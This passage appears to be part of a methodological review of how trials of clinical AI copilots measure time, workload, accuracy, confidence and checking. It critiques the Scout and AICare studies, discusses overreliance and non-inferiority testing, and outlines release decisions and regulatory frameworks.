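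### Cases, training and order

The Scout trial used real charts for staged tasks, which is a reasonable compromise. Real records contain the duplication and contradictions that make searching hard, and no patient's care depends on the answers to a staged task. Senior physicians chose charts of patients they knew, and the researchers excluded participants who already knew those patients.

Simulated records, like those in Kyoto, protect privacy and give researchers more control, but may be tidier than real ones. Trials in live care include the interruptions and time pressure that staged tasks leave out. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) describes an eight-month randomised trial of the copilot OrthoPilot at a Shanghai hospital. The researchers balanced the groups by type of disease, surgical complexity and type of admission. When patients are randomised, the same physician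 may treat people in both groups and carry habits from one to the other.

The mix of cases should match how clinicians will use the tool. All the Scout tasks were long templates, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the trial may underestimate the benefit because some real tasks, such as filling in large registry forms, take much longer. But in the first months of live use, about 31% of queries were quick look-ups of a particular fact, where there is less time to save. A hospital could estimate the overall saving by measuring the time saved on each kind of task and weighting it by how often staff do that task.

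Exclusions can also remove the hardest cases. The study in which residents edited drafts selected admissions at random, but only from stays of four to eight days, partly because longer records might not have fitted into the model's memory. Its results may not apply to long, complicated admissions, where a good summary could help most.

Participants in the Scout trial watched a training video and attended a 30-minute meeting. They had much less practice with Scout than with the record system, so they might have become faster with time. The instructions also asked them to verify their work when using Scout. Hospitals that don't remind staff to do this may see larger time savings but more errors. The trial did not report how much checking participants did.

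Everyone in a specialty worked through the same ten charts in the same order. Half used Scout for charts 1 to 5 and the other half used it for charts 6 to 10. Each chart was therefore reviewed both with and without Scout, so an unusually difficult chart could not count against only one condition.

### Timing, grading and choosing outcomes

Participants in the Scout trial timed themselves with a stopwatch and stopped when they were comfortable submitting the answer for review. Those who lost track of the time were instructed to restart the case, which would probably make the recorded time too short because they had already seen the chart. Takayama and colleagues avoided this problem by recording times automatically in their web system.

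Graders should not know which answers came from the copilot. Gao and colleagues removed names and conditions, put the answers in random order and converted them to a standard layout. One senior physician graded the answers in each specialty. That physician had chosen the charts and so was usually the best person to spot a missing detail, but with only one grader per specialty, nobody can tell whether another expert would have given similar scores.

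Blinded graders may still recognise the style of AI text, so Takayama and colleagues asked their graders to guess whether each document came from a physician alone, a physician with AI or the AI alone. If the blinding works, the graders should be right about a third of the time.

Researchers should also publicly state their main outcomes before they collect data, so that they cannot choose the most favourable ones afterwards. Gao and colleagues name two, completion time and workload, and describe their main analyses as prespecified, but they cite no public registration where readers could check this. Takayama and colleagues wrote their protocol before enrolling anyone but registered the trial six months after it ended.

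### How many participants and cases

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Gao and colleagues aimed to detect a fall in workload of 8 points out of 100. They took this target from earlier studies of AI documentation tools, so it reflects what other tools had achieved, which may not be the smallest change that clinicians would notice.

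They estimated power by simulation:

1. They generated data for 20 imaginary participants, each with a different usual level of workload, working on cases of varying difficulty.
2. They lowered the ratings by 8 points for cases completed with Scout and added random variation to every rating.
3. They analysed the data with the model planned for the real trial and recorded whether the effect was significant.
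4. They repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of assumptions and calculated the share of significant results.

Power was at least 85% under every combination, and above 99% for detecting a 25% reduction in time. Researchers can adapt simulation to a complicated design, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions. This simulation assumed that nobody would miss a form and that Scout would help every participant equally. It also did not estimate power to detect rare, dangerous errors. Even if none of the 100 answers completed with Scout had contained such an error, the true rate could have been about 3%.

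### Why repeated answers from one person are not independent

Some people give high workload ratings to everything, and some doctors write every document slowly. Ten ratings from one clinician therefore contain less information about clinicians in general than one rating from each of ten clinicians. A mixed-effects model takes this into account. For the Scout trial, it can be written as:

Rating = overall average + effect of Scout + difficulty of the chart + participant's usual level + unexplained variation

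The effects of Scout and of each chart are "fixed", meaning the model estimates a separate value for each. The participants' usual levels are "random", meaning the model treats them as a sample from a wider population of clinicians.

In the Kyoto trial, treating documents as independent would have led the researchers to report two significant effects that the data do not support. Physicians who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries an estimated 59 seconds faster than those who wrote from scratch. With a mixed-effects model, the 95% confidence interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower (p = 0.18). When Takayama and colleagues treated all 102 summaries as independent, the estimate stayed the same but the interval narrowed to between 118 and 1 seconds faster (p = 0.047). For referral letters, the AI group took 53 seconds longer, and the same change in analysis lowered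 the p-value from 0.08 to 0.002.

In a crossover, ignoring who gave each answer often makes the confidence interval too wide, because the analysis counts differences between people as noise even though the design has removed them from the comparison.

The Scout model assumes that the tool changes everyone's workload by the same amount, and it estimates a fall of 8.7 points, with an interval of 5.5 to 12.0. If the true benefit varied between participants with a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval should widen to roughly 4 to 14 points. Scout would still appear to reduce workload, but the size of the reduction would be much less certain.

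### What the Scout trial found

| Outcome | Without Scout | With Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 9.7 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −37.6% (−43.5% to −31.1%) |
| Raw TLX without physical demand | 32.8 | 24.1 | −8.7 (−12.0 to −5.5) |
| Effort | 41.6 | 23.6 | −18.0 (−22.7 to −13.4) |
| Mental demand | 37.6 | 21.0 | −16.6 (−21.2 to −12.0) |
| Temporal demand | 33.4 | 22.4 | −11.0 (−15.3 to −6.7) |
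| Frustration | 31.3 | 28.0 | −3.4 (−8.4 to 1.7) |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 20.1 | 24.9 | +4.8 (1.9 to 7.8) |
| Accuracy, out of 10 | 8.08 | 8.28 | +0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Completeness, out of 10 | 7.39 | 8.23 | +0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Relevance, out of 10 | 8.50 | 8.55 | +0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

With Scout, participants worked faster and with less effort, and graders scored their answers at least as highly, but participants rated their own performance 4.8 points worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of information they have not found themselves, and that the gap might narrow with practice. A little extra doubt could be useful if it leads clinicians to check more, but the trial did not measure confidence in individual answers, so it cannot show whether participants doubted the answers that needed checking.

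The size of the workload benefit depends heavily on which items are averaged. Gao and colleagues left out physical demand, which is sensible for desk work. The table below shows the result for other combinations of items, assuming physical demand would not have changed.

| Items in the average | Change with Scout |
|---|---|
| Frustration and performance | +0.7 |
| All six items | −7.3 |
| Five items, as in the trial | −8.7 |
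| Physician Task Load (effort and mental, physical and temporal demand) | −11.4 |
| Effort, mental demand and temporal demand | −15.2 |

The three-item average would have shown a 41% fall in workload instead of 27%. That fall would also have passed Bang's 10-point threshold for a meaningful difference, which the five-item score did not reach. The trial deserves credit for including frustration and performance, the two items on which Scout did least well.

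Duke's publicity is more selective than its paper. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Scout learning and coming into focus* mentions only the three workload items that clearly improved. It also says that Scout takes one to three minutes to complete tasks that normally take hours, whereas the trial's tasks took about ten minutes without Scout and six with it. The institute's *Meet Scout* says that users "match the quality of expert outputs", but the trial compared them with colleagues, including trainees and transplant coordinators, who used the record system alone.

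The scoring direction of the performance item can also change the overall workload score. In the OrthoPilot trial, mental demand was 16 points lower with the copilot, effort 18, frustration 14 and temporal demand 5, while physical demand was unchanged. Self-rated performance was 7 points higher, with higher scores meaning better performance. Reversing that item, as the standard form requires, gives an average fall of 10 points across the six items. Averaging the scores as reported would give a fall of only 7.7.

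### Testing whether quality held up

A copilot may reduce accuracy even when a study finds no significant difference, though studies often conclude from such a result that it did not. For example, clinicians might diagnose 80 of 100 cases correctly without a copilot and 76 of 100 similar cases with it. If we treat every case as independent for simplicity, the standard error of this 4-percentage-point fall is √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.76 × 0.24/100), or about 5.9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.5. The difference is not significant, but the copilot could be causing an extra wrong diagnosis in about one case in seven.

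*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. The researchers made the mistake of concluding that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. They had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100.

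A non-inferiority test assesses whether the copilot is worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand. In the Scout trial, the margin was 0.5 points on the 10-point quality scales, so the tool passed if the whole confidence interval for the difference in scores lay above −0.5. The examples below show why this differs from testing for a significant difference.

| Difference in quality (95% confidence interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
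|---|---|---|
| +0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6) | No | Yes |
| −0.1 (−0.7 to 0.5) | No | Not shown |
| −0.3 (−0.45 to −0.15) | Yes, worse | Yes |
| −0.9 (−1.2 to −0.6) | Yes, worse | No |

The top row matches Scout's result for accuracy. Scout also passed for completeness and relevance. The whole interval for completeness was above zero, which suggests that answers were more complete with Scout, although the researchers had not planned to test for that.

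The margin needs a clinical reason, because almost any copilot would pass with a wide enough one. On Scout's accuracy scale, 8 means no clinically significant errors and 7 allows one moderately important error, such as a wrong detail of cancer staging. Gao and colleagues set the margin at half the distance between adjacent scores, and the graders agreed that a difference this small would not be noticeable in practice. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a review of trials across medicine, found that only about half justified the size of their margin. According to *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, only 9.2% of a sample of trials from 2022 and 2023 gave the margin when they registered.

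Even a well-chosen margin applies only to the average score. The interval for accuracy includes a fall of 0.20 points. That fall could come from slightly less precise answers throughout, or from 4 in 100 answers dropping from 8 to 3, a score given to misleading answers with invented content that could cause harm. If other answers improved, even more could fail this way without lowering the average further. A safety study should therefore also report how many answers in each condition fell below an acceptable score.

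Non-inferiority tests usually need large samples. If true accuracy is 80% both with and without the copilot, a study needs about 1,000 independent cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 5 percentage points. Careless measurement can help a poor tool pass these tests. For example, a grader who gives nearly every answer an 8 will find little difference between conditions, however different the answers are.

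### Missing forms, many outcomes and small subgroups

Participants in the Scout trial failed to submit 11 of the 200 workload forms, and the analysis left these cases out. That works if the missing ratings would have been similar to other ratings from the same people on similar cases, but not if participants skipped the form after their most frustrating cases. If all 11 were Scout cases that would have scored 60, Scout's average would rise from about 24 to 28, and the fall in workload would shrink from 8.7 points to about 5. Workload still falls under this pessimistic assumption, which is worth reporting. Larger losses are harder to dismiss, as in the trial comparing two scribes, where HIStalk reports that the survey analysis covered only 136 of the 160 clinicians.

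Testing many outcomes increases the chance of a false alarm. If a copilot has no effect and researchers test ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 0.05 threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant. Gao and colleagues tested ten outcomes in three groups (two main outcomes, five workload items and three quality scores) and used the Holm–Bonferroni correction within each group. For five outcomes, this method multiplies the smallest p-value by five, the next by four, and so on. The performance item had the fourth-smallest p-value in the workload group, so the correction doubled it from about 0.0015 to 0.003, which is still significant.

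Frustration was the only workload item without a significant change (p = 0.19), but the confidence interval includes a fall of 8 points, so frustration may well have fallen. Gao and colleagues say the result probably reflects the mental effort of checking Scout's output and adjusting to a new way of working. The trial cannot support this explanation because it did not measure how much effort checking took.

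Analysing subgroups multiplies the number of tests again and leaves fewer people in each. Five of the seven specialties in the Scout trial had only two participants, so any difference between the conditions in those five could easily come from one person's habits. Gao and colleagues rightly advise against drawing conclusions from them. Even with no real effect, testing seven specialties would give a 30% chance of a significant result in at least one.

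Subgroup results can look persuasive even when a trial finds no significant overall effect. A trial at Singapore General Hospital tested Peach, a chatbot that helps doctors assess patients before surgery, and found no significant reduction in documentation time overall. It did find savings of 5.8 minutes for moderately complex patients (p = 0.010) and 4.6 minutes for experienced physicians (p = 0.040). The Straits Times' *AI chatbot to help SGH save money, time with pre-surgery assessments* (2025) reports that Peach will save the hospital up to 660 hours of doctors' time a year, but the trial's overall result does not firmly support a saving of any size.

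Peach may help experienced physicians more than their junior colleagues, but to show this, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly. A significant result for experienced physicians and a non-significant one for juniors would not be enough. If Peach saved experienced physicians 4.6 minutes and juniors 2 minutes, for example, researchers should test whether the 2.6-minute gap could be due to chance. Such a test usually needs far more participants than a test of the overall effect, so most copilot studies can only use subgroup results to decide what to investigate next.

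## Reading the measures together: the AICare study

Studies rarely use all of these measures at once. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, which Zhu, Sui and colleagues presented in April 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, measured workload, confidence, accuracy and checking as clinicians used a copilot called AICare. With AICare, clinicians reported less workload and more confidence, and got slightly more cases right. The less experienced participants also became more confident, but they got slightly fewer cases right and checked less than their senior colleagues.

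### What AICare does and how the researchers tested it

AICare uses records from many visits to estimate the risk of death within a year for people on long-term dialysis for kidney failure, and the risk of spontaneous birth before 37 weeks for women expecting twins. The main display is a curve of the patient's predicted risk across visits. A list beside it shows test results and other risk factors, each with a percentage for its influence on the prediction. Clicking on a factor adds its history to the curve. A large language model turns these findings into a written summary with advice, and a separate view compares the patient with others.

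The written advice is probably the hardest part to check. The developers instructed the language model to leave out the patient's actual values, so a clinician cannot match a sentence to a number in the record. One chief physician noticed that the text flagged digestive disease when the recorded value was zero. Zhu and colleagues recommend that future systems link each statement to the data behind it. The study used DeepSeek models from 2024 and 2025, and current models may make fewer such mistakes.

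The 16 participants came from two kidney departments and one obstetrics department in China and ranged from medical students and nurses to chief physicians. After a ten-minute tutorial that included a warning that the AI could be wrong, each assessed ten real, anonymised cases. They used AICare for five cases and a static summary of the same kind of patient data for the other five. Nine participants started with AICare and seven with the summary. For each case, they placed the patient's risk in one of four bands (0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or 75–100%) and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They completed the NASA-TLX after each block of five cases.

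| Measure | Participants | Static summary | AICare | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Time per case | 12 | 113 seconds | 118 seconds | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 8 | 62.5% (25 of 40) | 72.5% (29 of 40) | 0.619 |

Workload fell modestly, by 5.9 points, which is less than the 10 points that Bang treats as the smallest meaningful difference. If the p-value comes from a simple paired comparison, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. The researchers report only the total score, so readers cannot tell which of the six items improved. The performance item probably overlaps with confidence. If it improved by the same share of its scale as confidence did, it would account for nearly 2 of the 5.9 points.

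Zhu and colleagues conclude that AICare reduced workload "without compromising diagnostic accuracy", but the accuracy data are too sparse to support this. The difference in accuracy amounts to only four judgements. If all 80 judgements are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 30, so a non-inferiority test with any reasonable margin would fail.

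The accuracy results also cover only the eight participants from one department, at a regional hospital. The researchers say that only this department had reliable outcomes and sufficient numbers. However, they also list the outcomes of the selected cases in the other two departments, so it is unclear why they could not score those participants' answers too.

It is also unclear how many of the ten patients at the regional hospital died. The paper lists five deaths in its description of the cases, but it reports that the AI correctly cleared 85.7% of survivors, which is six out of seven and implies three deaths. The researchers may have swapped the figures for the two kidney departments, since they list three deaths for the other one. Participants scored 62.5% without AI. Rating every patient as low risk would have scored 70% if three died, but 50% if five did, so readers cannot tell whether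 the participants' result was poor or fairly good.

### Senior and junior clinicians

The averages combine two groups whose results differ. The number of people behind each result is in brackets.

| Measure | Seniors, without and with AICare | Juniors, without and with AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX | 44.4 and 38.4 (9) | 51.5 and 45.7 (7) |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.51 and 3.73 (9) | 3.00 and 3.69 (7) |
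| Right judgements | 14 and 20 of 25 (5) | 11 and 9 of 15 (3) |
| Time per case, in seconds | 114 and 132 (9) | 111 and 75 (3) |
| Pages through the risk-factor list | 2.0 with AICare (9) | 0.9 with AICare (3) |
| Hovers over points on the risk curve | 2.1 with AICare (9) | 0.6 with AICare (3) |
| Moves between past and current data | 1.7 with AICare (9) | 0.4 with AICare (3) |

The p-values for these groups are a poor guide to the size of the effects. Workload fell by almost the same amount in both groups (5.8 and 6.0 points), although Zhu and colleagues describe the fall as particularly pronounced among juniors. The juniors' fall was significant (p = 0.028) and the seniors' was not (p = 0.306), probably because the seniors' ratings varied more from person to person. For confidence, the seniors' rise of 0.22 points was significant, while the juniors' rise of 0.69 was not, although it was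 three times as large.

Overreliance could explain the juniors' results. If they accepted AICare's risk estimates without much thought, they would finish sooner, find the work easier, feel more confident and check less, and they would be wrong whenever the AI was. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes young pathologists as the most vulnerable to automation bias. But *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, which also reported overreliance, apparently found no significant difference between experts and less experienced examiners.

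Chance could easily explain the juniors' lower accuracy with AICare. If their true accuracy were two thirds in both conditions, three juniors each judging five cases with AICare and five without would still get at least two fewer right with it more than a quarter of the time. The three juniors also could not be split evenly between the two sets of five cases, so they may have had harder cases with the copilot. Without AI, juniors did better than seniors (73% against 56%), which is another sign of noise. Even the difference between the seniors' gain and the juniors' loss is not statistically significant (p is about 0.08 if all 80 judgements are independent).

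If the juniors relied too much on the AI, their mistakes should also match the AI's. The AI alone was right on eight of the ten cases. If each junior had seen one of its two mistakes and copied every prediction, they would have got 12 of 15 right. They got nine, so either all three saw both mistakes or they rejected some correct predictions. The researchers deliberately included cases where the AI was wrong so they could count how often participants agreed with its right and wrong predictions, but they do not report this.

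On the 12-item trust scale, the juniors gave AICare an average of 4.9 out of 7 and the seniors gave it 5.4, so the juniors' ratings do not suggest unusual faith in the copilot either. The seniors checked more but also reported more trust, which is another reason not to use trust questionnaires as a measure of checking.

The study is also unclear about who the juniors were. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as having five years of experience or less, but their table of participants lists only five such people and the results include seven juniors. All three juniors with accuracy scores worked at the regional hospital, where only one participant had five years or less, so at least two of the three had more experience than the definition allows. Judging by the counts in each department, the same three also supplied all of the juniors' timing and checking data.

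The other four juniors, two medical students, an intern and a resident at the other kidney department, fit the idea of a novice much better. Their confidence also seems to have risen most. The departments' averages imply a rise of about 0.9 points, compared with about 0.4 for the three juniors at the regional hospital, assuming that the confidence of the only senior in their department did not change. These four were the people whose confidence most needed testing, but the study has the least information about them because it reports neither their accuracy nor their checking.

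### Did checking make clinicians more confident?

Zhu and colleagues list "Verification drives confidence" as a finding, arguing that clinicians became surer because they could test the AI's reasoning against the patient's data. In interviews, one chief physician described using AICare as "a process of verification and comparison", and an attending physician said that seeing the test results behind a point on the curve increased her trust. These accounts make the explanation plausible for some participants, but the quantitative results do not establish it.

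Juniors checked less than seniors but gained more confidence, the opposite of what a simple version of the claim predicts. This does not refute the claim, because the confidence figures cover seven juniors and the checking figures only three. A better test would be whether each clinician was more confident on the cases they checked more. The 12 recordings should contain about 60 cases completed with AICare, enough for a first look, but the researchers report no such analysis.

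The counts may not measure checking very well either. Seniors spent 76% longer on each case with AICare, so they had more time to move the cursor. Per minute, they paged through the list only about 1.2 times as often as juniors, although they still hovered over the curve twice as often and moved between views 2.4 times as often. Some of the hovering may have been to make out what the display showed. Several participants complained that the curve became messy or overwhelming when it showed many test results at once. The counts would not distinguish a clinician who hovered over six crowded points to find one potassium value from one who meant to check all six.

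The researchers counted these actions only when participants were using AICare, because the static summary had no interactive features. The counts therefore cannot show whether the copilot made anyone check more or less than usual. They also do not cover the written advice, so a participant could have scored highly on all three measures and still accepted a false statement in the text.

A further problem is that the control had neither the interactive charts nor the AI predictions and advice that AICare combined. Participants may have found the work easier, and felt surer, simply because they could see a trend without comparing rows of numbers. In several interview comments, participants praised the charts for this. A resident, for instance, said the curve made it easy to connect a drop in haemoglobin with bleeding.

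Research on displays without an AI copilot suggests that charts could explain at least part of the effect. *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance* (Lin, Trbovich and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies of software that combines an intensive care patient's data on one screen. Decision accuracy improved in 8 of the 11 studies that measured it, although one of those 8 compared electronic with paper records. Workload fell significantly in 3 of the 7 studies that measured it with the NASA-TLX.

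Lin and colleagues also pooled individual ratings from several studies. Median mental demand was 17 for paper and 10 or less for electronic displays, on a scale up to 22. But the ratings for paper came from a single study of 26 people, so differences between the studies may explain some of the gap. When the comparison was with another electronic display, as it was in the AICare study, only effort improved significantly. The charts are therefore a plausible but unproven alternative explanation for the lower workload with AICare. A third condition, with AICare's charts but no predictions or advice, would have separated the effect of the charts from that of the AI.

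Even if looking at the evidence did make clinicians more confident, that would help only if they became surer of right answers than of wrong ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* suggests that supporting citations make an AI's wrong answers more persuasive as well as its right ones. Among physicians who had first answered wrongly, 77% of responses adopted the AI's correct answer when its citation supported it, compared with 34% when it did not. Physicians who had first been right kept their answer 35% of the time when the AI's wrong answer had a supporting citation, compared with 92% when it did not. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and wrong answers that a source seems to support may be more plausible anyway. Still, these physicians could have opened a citation, read it carefully and become more confident in a mistake.

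Zhu and colleagues present it as a benefit that AICare allows clinicians to "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy". It would be a benefit if clinicians could tell good predictions from bad ones by examining the evidence, because they would no longer have to rely on the AI's average performance. If they cannot, their confidence will rise on the bad predictions too. The researchers could examine this with their existing data, since each answer at the regional hospital came with a confidence rating and a known outcome. They could compare confidence on right and wrong answers in each condition. They could also use the four risk bands to test calibration, for example by checking whether between 50% and 75% of the patients in the third band died.

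The researchers acknowledge several limits, including the small sample, the use of past records and a display that sometimes added to the mental work. They also warn that junior clinicians may accept the AI's output as a verified conclusion, and could gradually lose the skill to catch its mistakes. To prevent this, they suggest "cognitive forcing functions", which make users think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own estimate first. The warning about junior clinicians deserves more weight than the paper's conclusion that AICare's design empowers clinicians to verify its output actively. The seniors' behaviour is consistent with that conclusion, but the juniors' behaviour gives it little support.

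### How to interpret a combination of results

A drop in workload is more worrying when clinicians also check less, as an older experiment with medication alerts shows. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed the work of 120 senior medical students who prescribed drugs for simulated patients. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. The students prescribed with correct alerts, without alerts, and with incorrect alerts that missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one instead. They could look up any drug in a built-in reference.

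Students spent 34% of their time in the reference when they had no alerts, 27% when the alerts were incorrect and 18% when they were correct. Fewer students looked up the dangerous drug when the alerts were incorrect than when there were none, and those who did not look it up were more likely to prescribe it. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed the dangerous drug had reported a lower cognitive load than those who caught it. If researchers had measured only workload, the students who missed the drug would have seemed to be having an easier time.

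With incorrect alerts, 46% of participants prescribed the dangerous drug despite opening the page that warned against it, compared with 35% without alerts. Lyell and colleagues suggest that people who rely on alerts may think less about what they read. A high checking rate is therefore reassuring only if clinicians also catch errors. The participants were students using simple rule-based alerts, so the percentages may not apply to experienced clinicians with a modern copilot.

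The table below lists combinations of results that a copilot study might find, with competing explanations and a further test for each. "Up" and "down" mean changes from working without the copilot, and "flat" means the study was large enough to rule out an important change. Overall accuracy in the AICare study does not count as flat because the result is too imprecise. Checking is "high" or "low" compared with another group or with the same clinicians' usual practice.

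Researchers should look up each group of clinicians in the table separately. Taken at face value, AICare's results for senior clinicians match the first row and its results for junior clinicians match the fifth, so an average of the two would not reflect either group's experience.

| Workload | Confidence | Accuracy | Checking | Plausible readings | Test to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
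| Down | Up | Up | High | The AI's predictions help, or a clearer display does | Add a condition with the same display but no AI output |
| Down | Up | Up | Low | Clinicians follow an AI that is usually right, or they check its output from memory | Plant a few errors and see whether clinicians catch them |
| Down | Up | Flat | High | Clinicians were underconfident before, or the evidence reassures them even when the AI is wrong | Compare confidence on right and wrong answers, with and without the AI |
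| Down | Up | Flat | Low | The copilot saves effort safely, or gains from its right outputs hide losses from its wrong ones | Report accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs, with a group that cannot see them |
| Down | Up | Down | Low | Clinicians follow wrong outputs, reject right ones, or happened to get harder cases | Count how often their mistakes match the AI's, then repeat with more clinicians and balanced cases |
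| Down | Flat | Up | High | Clinicians do not realise they have improved, or a coarse scale hides a rise in confidence | Ask for confidence as a percentage on each case |
| Up | Flat | Up | High | Checking catches errors but takes effort, or the copilot is still unfamiliar | Measure again after several weeks of use |
| Up | Up | Flat | High | Clinicians check the wrong outputs too rarely, or they check them but miss the errors | Compare checking rates and catch rates on planted errors |
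| Up | Flat | Down | Low | The display distracts clinicians, or wrong outputs mislead them | Test the display with the AI's output hidden, and compare accuracy on right and wrong outputs |

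## Using the results to decide on release and to monitor use

After measuring accuracy, workload, confidence and checking, a hospital has to decide whether clinicians may use the copilot, and on which wards and shifts. It can organise the decision as a safety argument, which starts from a specific way a patient could be harmed. For each hazard, the hospital sets out the relevant evidence, the result it would accept, and what it will do if the copilot falls short. It should set the thresholds before it sees the results, because people who have already paid for software can talk themselves into accepting poor results.

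### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants a copilot to draft discharge summaries. The hazard is that a tired doctor signs a summary that leaves out a blood thinner, the patient's family doctor doesn't renew the prescription, and the patient has a stroke.

In a pilot, the hospital randomly assigns each patient an AI-drafted or an ordinary summary. Reviewers check 2,000 signed summaries of each kind from day shifts and 2,000 of each kind from night shifts, without knowing which kind they are reading. They correct any errors before the hospital sends the summaries out. In a separate simulation, 60 doctors at the end of a day shift and 60 at the end of a night shift each review a summary with one planted error. All the results below are invented.

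| Measure | Threshold set in advance | Day shifts | Night shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed summaries with an important error, without and with the copilot | 95% confidence interval rules out a rise of 1.5 points | 3.0% and 2.5% (change −1.5 to +0.5) | 3.0% and 4.0% (change −0.1 to +2.1) |
| Planted errors caught | Whole interval above 60% | 48 of 60 (68% to 88%) | 33 of 60 (42% to 67%) |
| Planted errors signed with at least 90% confidence | No more than 15% | 6 of 60 (10%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
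| Change in raw TLX | Fall of at least 5 points | −9 | −14 |

The hospital releases the copilot for day shifts only. At night it met the workload threshold easily and missed the other three. The rise in errors at night was not statistically significant, but the hospital had asked for evidence that the copilot was not much worse, and the results did not provide it.

If the hospital had instead scored each measure and added up the scores, the large fall in workload at night could have offset the extra errors. Treating accuracy as a separate condition prevents this. A less exhausted doctor might make fewer mistakes with other patients that night, but the hospital would need to count those mistakes to show this, for instance prescribing errors on the same shift. The lower workload score is weak evidence for it, since the doctors may have just read the drafts less carefully.

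This example sets no threshold for checking, because the data on checking are mainly useful for finding a remedy. If doctors opened the source behind the medication list for 70% of summaries by day and 25% at night, the hospital could have a pharmacist check the list at night, or print the source beside each drug, and then repeat the night tests. If doctors had opened the sources equally often on both shifts, reminding them to check would probably not help.

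In a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year, the margin of 1.5 points would allow up to 300 more summaries with an important error. A hospital that finds this unacceptable could choose a margin of 0.5 points, but it would need about 18,000 summaries of each kind to give a copilot that doesn't change the error rate an 80% chance of passing.

### What regulators and guidelines ask for

None of the main frameworks requires a workload score. They cover reliance more than workload, but mostly address whether clinicians are able to check the AI, which is easier to demonstrate than whether they check it.

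DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published by an international group of experts in 2022, comes closest to covering the measures a hospital needs. It applies to small, early studies of decision-support AI in live clinical use and has 17 items specific to AI. Researchers who follow it describe their human-factors methods, report on usability and on how users' performance changes as they learn the system, and state how often users agreed with the AI and why they did not follow its advice when they disagreed. The usability item does not require a workload scale. The guideline sets no performance standard, so a study could comply fully even if it showed that clinicians accepted every error the AI made.

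In the United States, how a copilot is regulated depends largely on whether it counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency decides this. Under a 2016 law, software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four criteria. One of them rules out software that analyses medical images, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so an AI that reads mammograms is a device. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

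The FDA now discusses automation bias under this fourth criterion. Cooley calls the agency's evidence for this concern thin, although the planted-error trial in Pakistan gives the concern some support. According to National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates. This makes sense, since a clinician with 30 seconds cannot review much. But clinicians may not review a copilot's output even when it gives them everything they need to do so, and the criterion does not require evidence of what they do.

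For copilots that are medical devices, the FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that representative users carry out the critical tasks, usually in a simulation, with at least 15 people from each group of users. Manufacturers record any errors that could cause serious harm, which could include signing a wrong summary, and ask users why they made them. A test of this size is better at exposing a confusing display than at estimating how often clinicians miss mistakes. If one user in ten would make a particular error, there is about a one in five chance that none of the 15 people tested would make it. Both FDA documents are nonbinding.

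Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which will be binding, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. The article does not prescribe a test of whether they do any of this, and it doesn't mention workload.

It does not yet apply to copilots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. A copilot already on the market by then will come under the rules only if its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. The regulation also softened a duty that already applies, so organisations now have to take measures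 to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a European Commission proposal of December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where few of its requirements apply directly. The July regulation kept them within the high-risk rules, as Taylor Wessing had expected from the political agreement in May (*AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*). However, the Commission can still limit particular requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

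Scholars have asked for broader testing than regulators do. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) propose testing AI at three levels: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects the institutions around it. They found that most existing tests cover only the first. For discharge summaries, the three levels would measure errors in the drafts, errors in what doctors sign, and effects such as heavier patient lists or junior doctors who never learn to write a summary.

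| Framework | Status in December 2026 | Workload | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Voluntary reporting guideline | Optional, as part of human factors | Asks for agreement with the AI and reasons for departing from it |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Nonbinding | Not requested | Asks whether clinicians can review the basis for the advice |
| FDA human-factors guidance | Nonbinding, for devices | Relevant only if it leads to errors | Recommends tests of critical tasks with users |
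| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for medical devices from August 2028 | Not mentioned | Requires a design that allows oversight, with no set test |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Academic proposal | Suggested, as part of testing how people use the system | Suggested in the same way |

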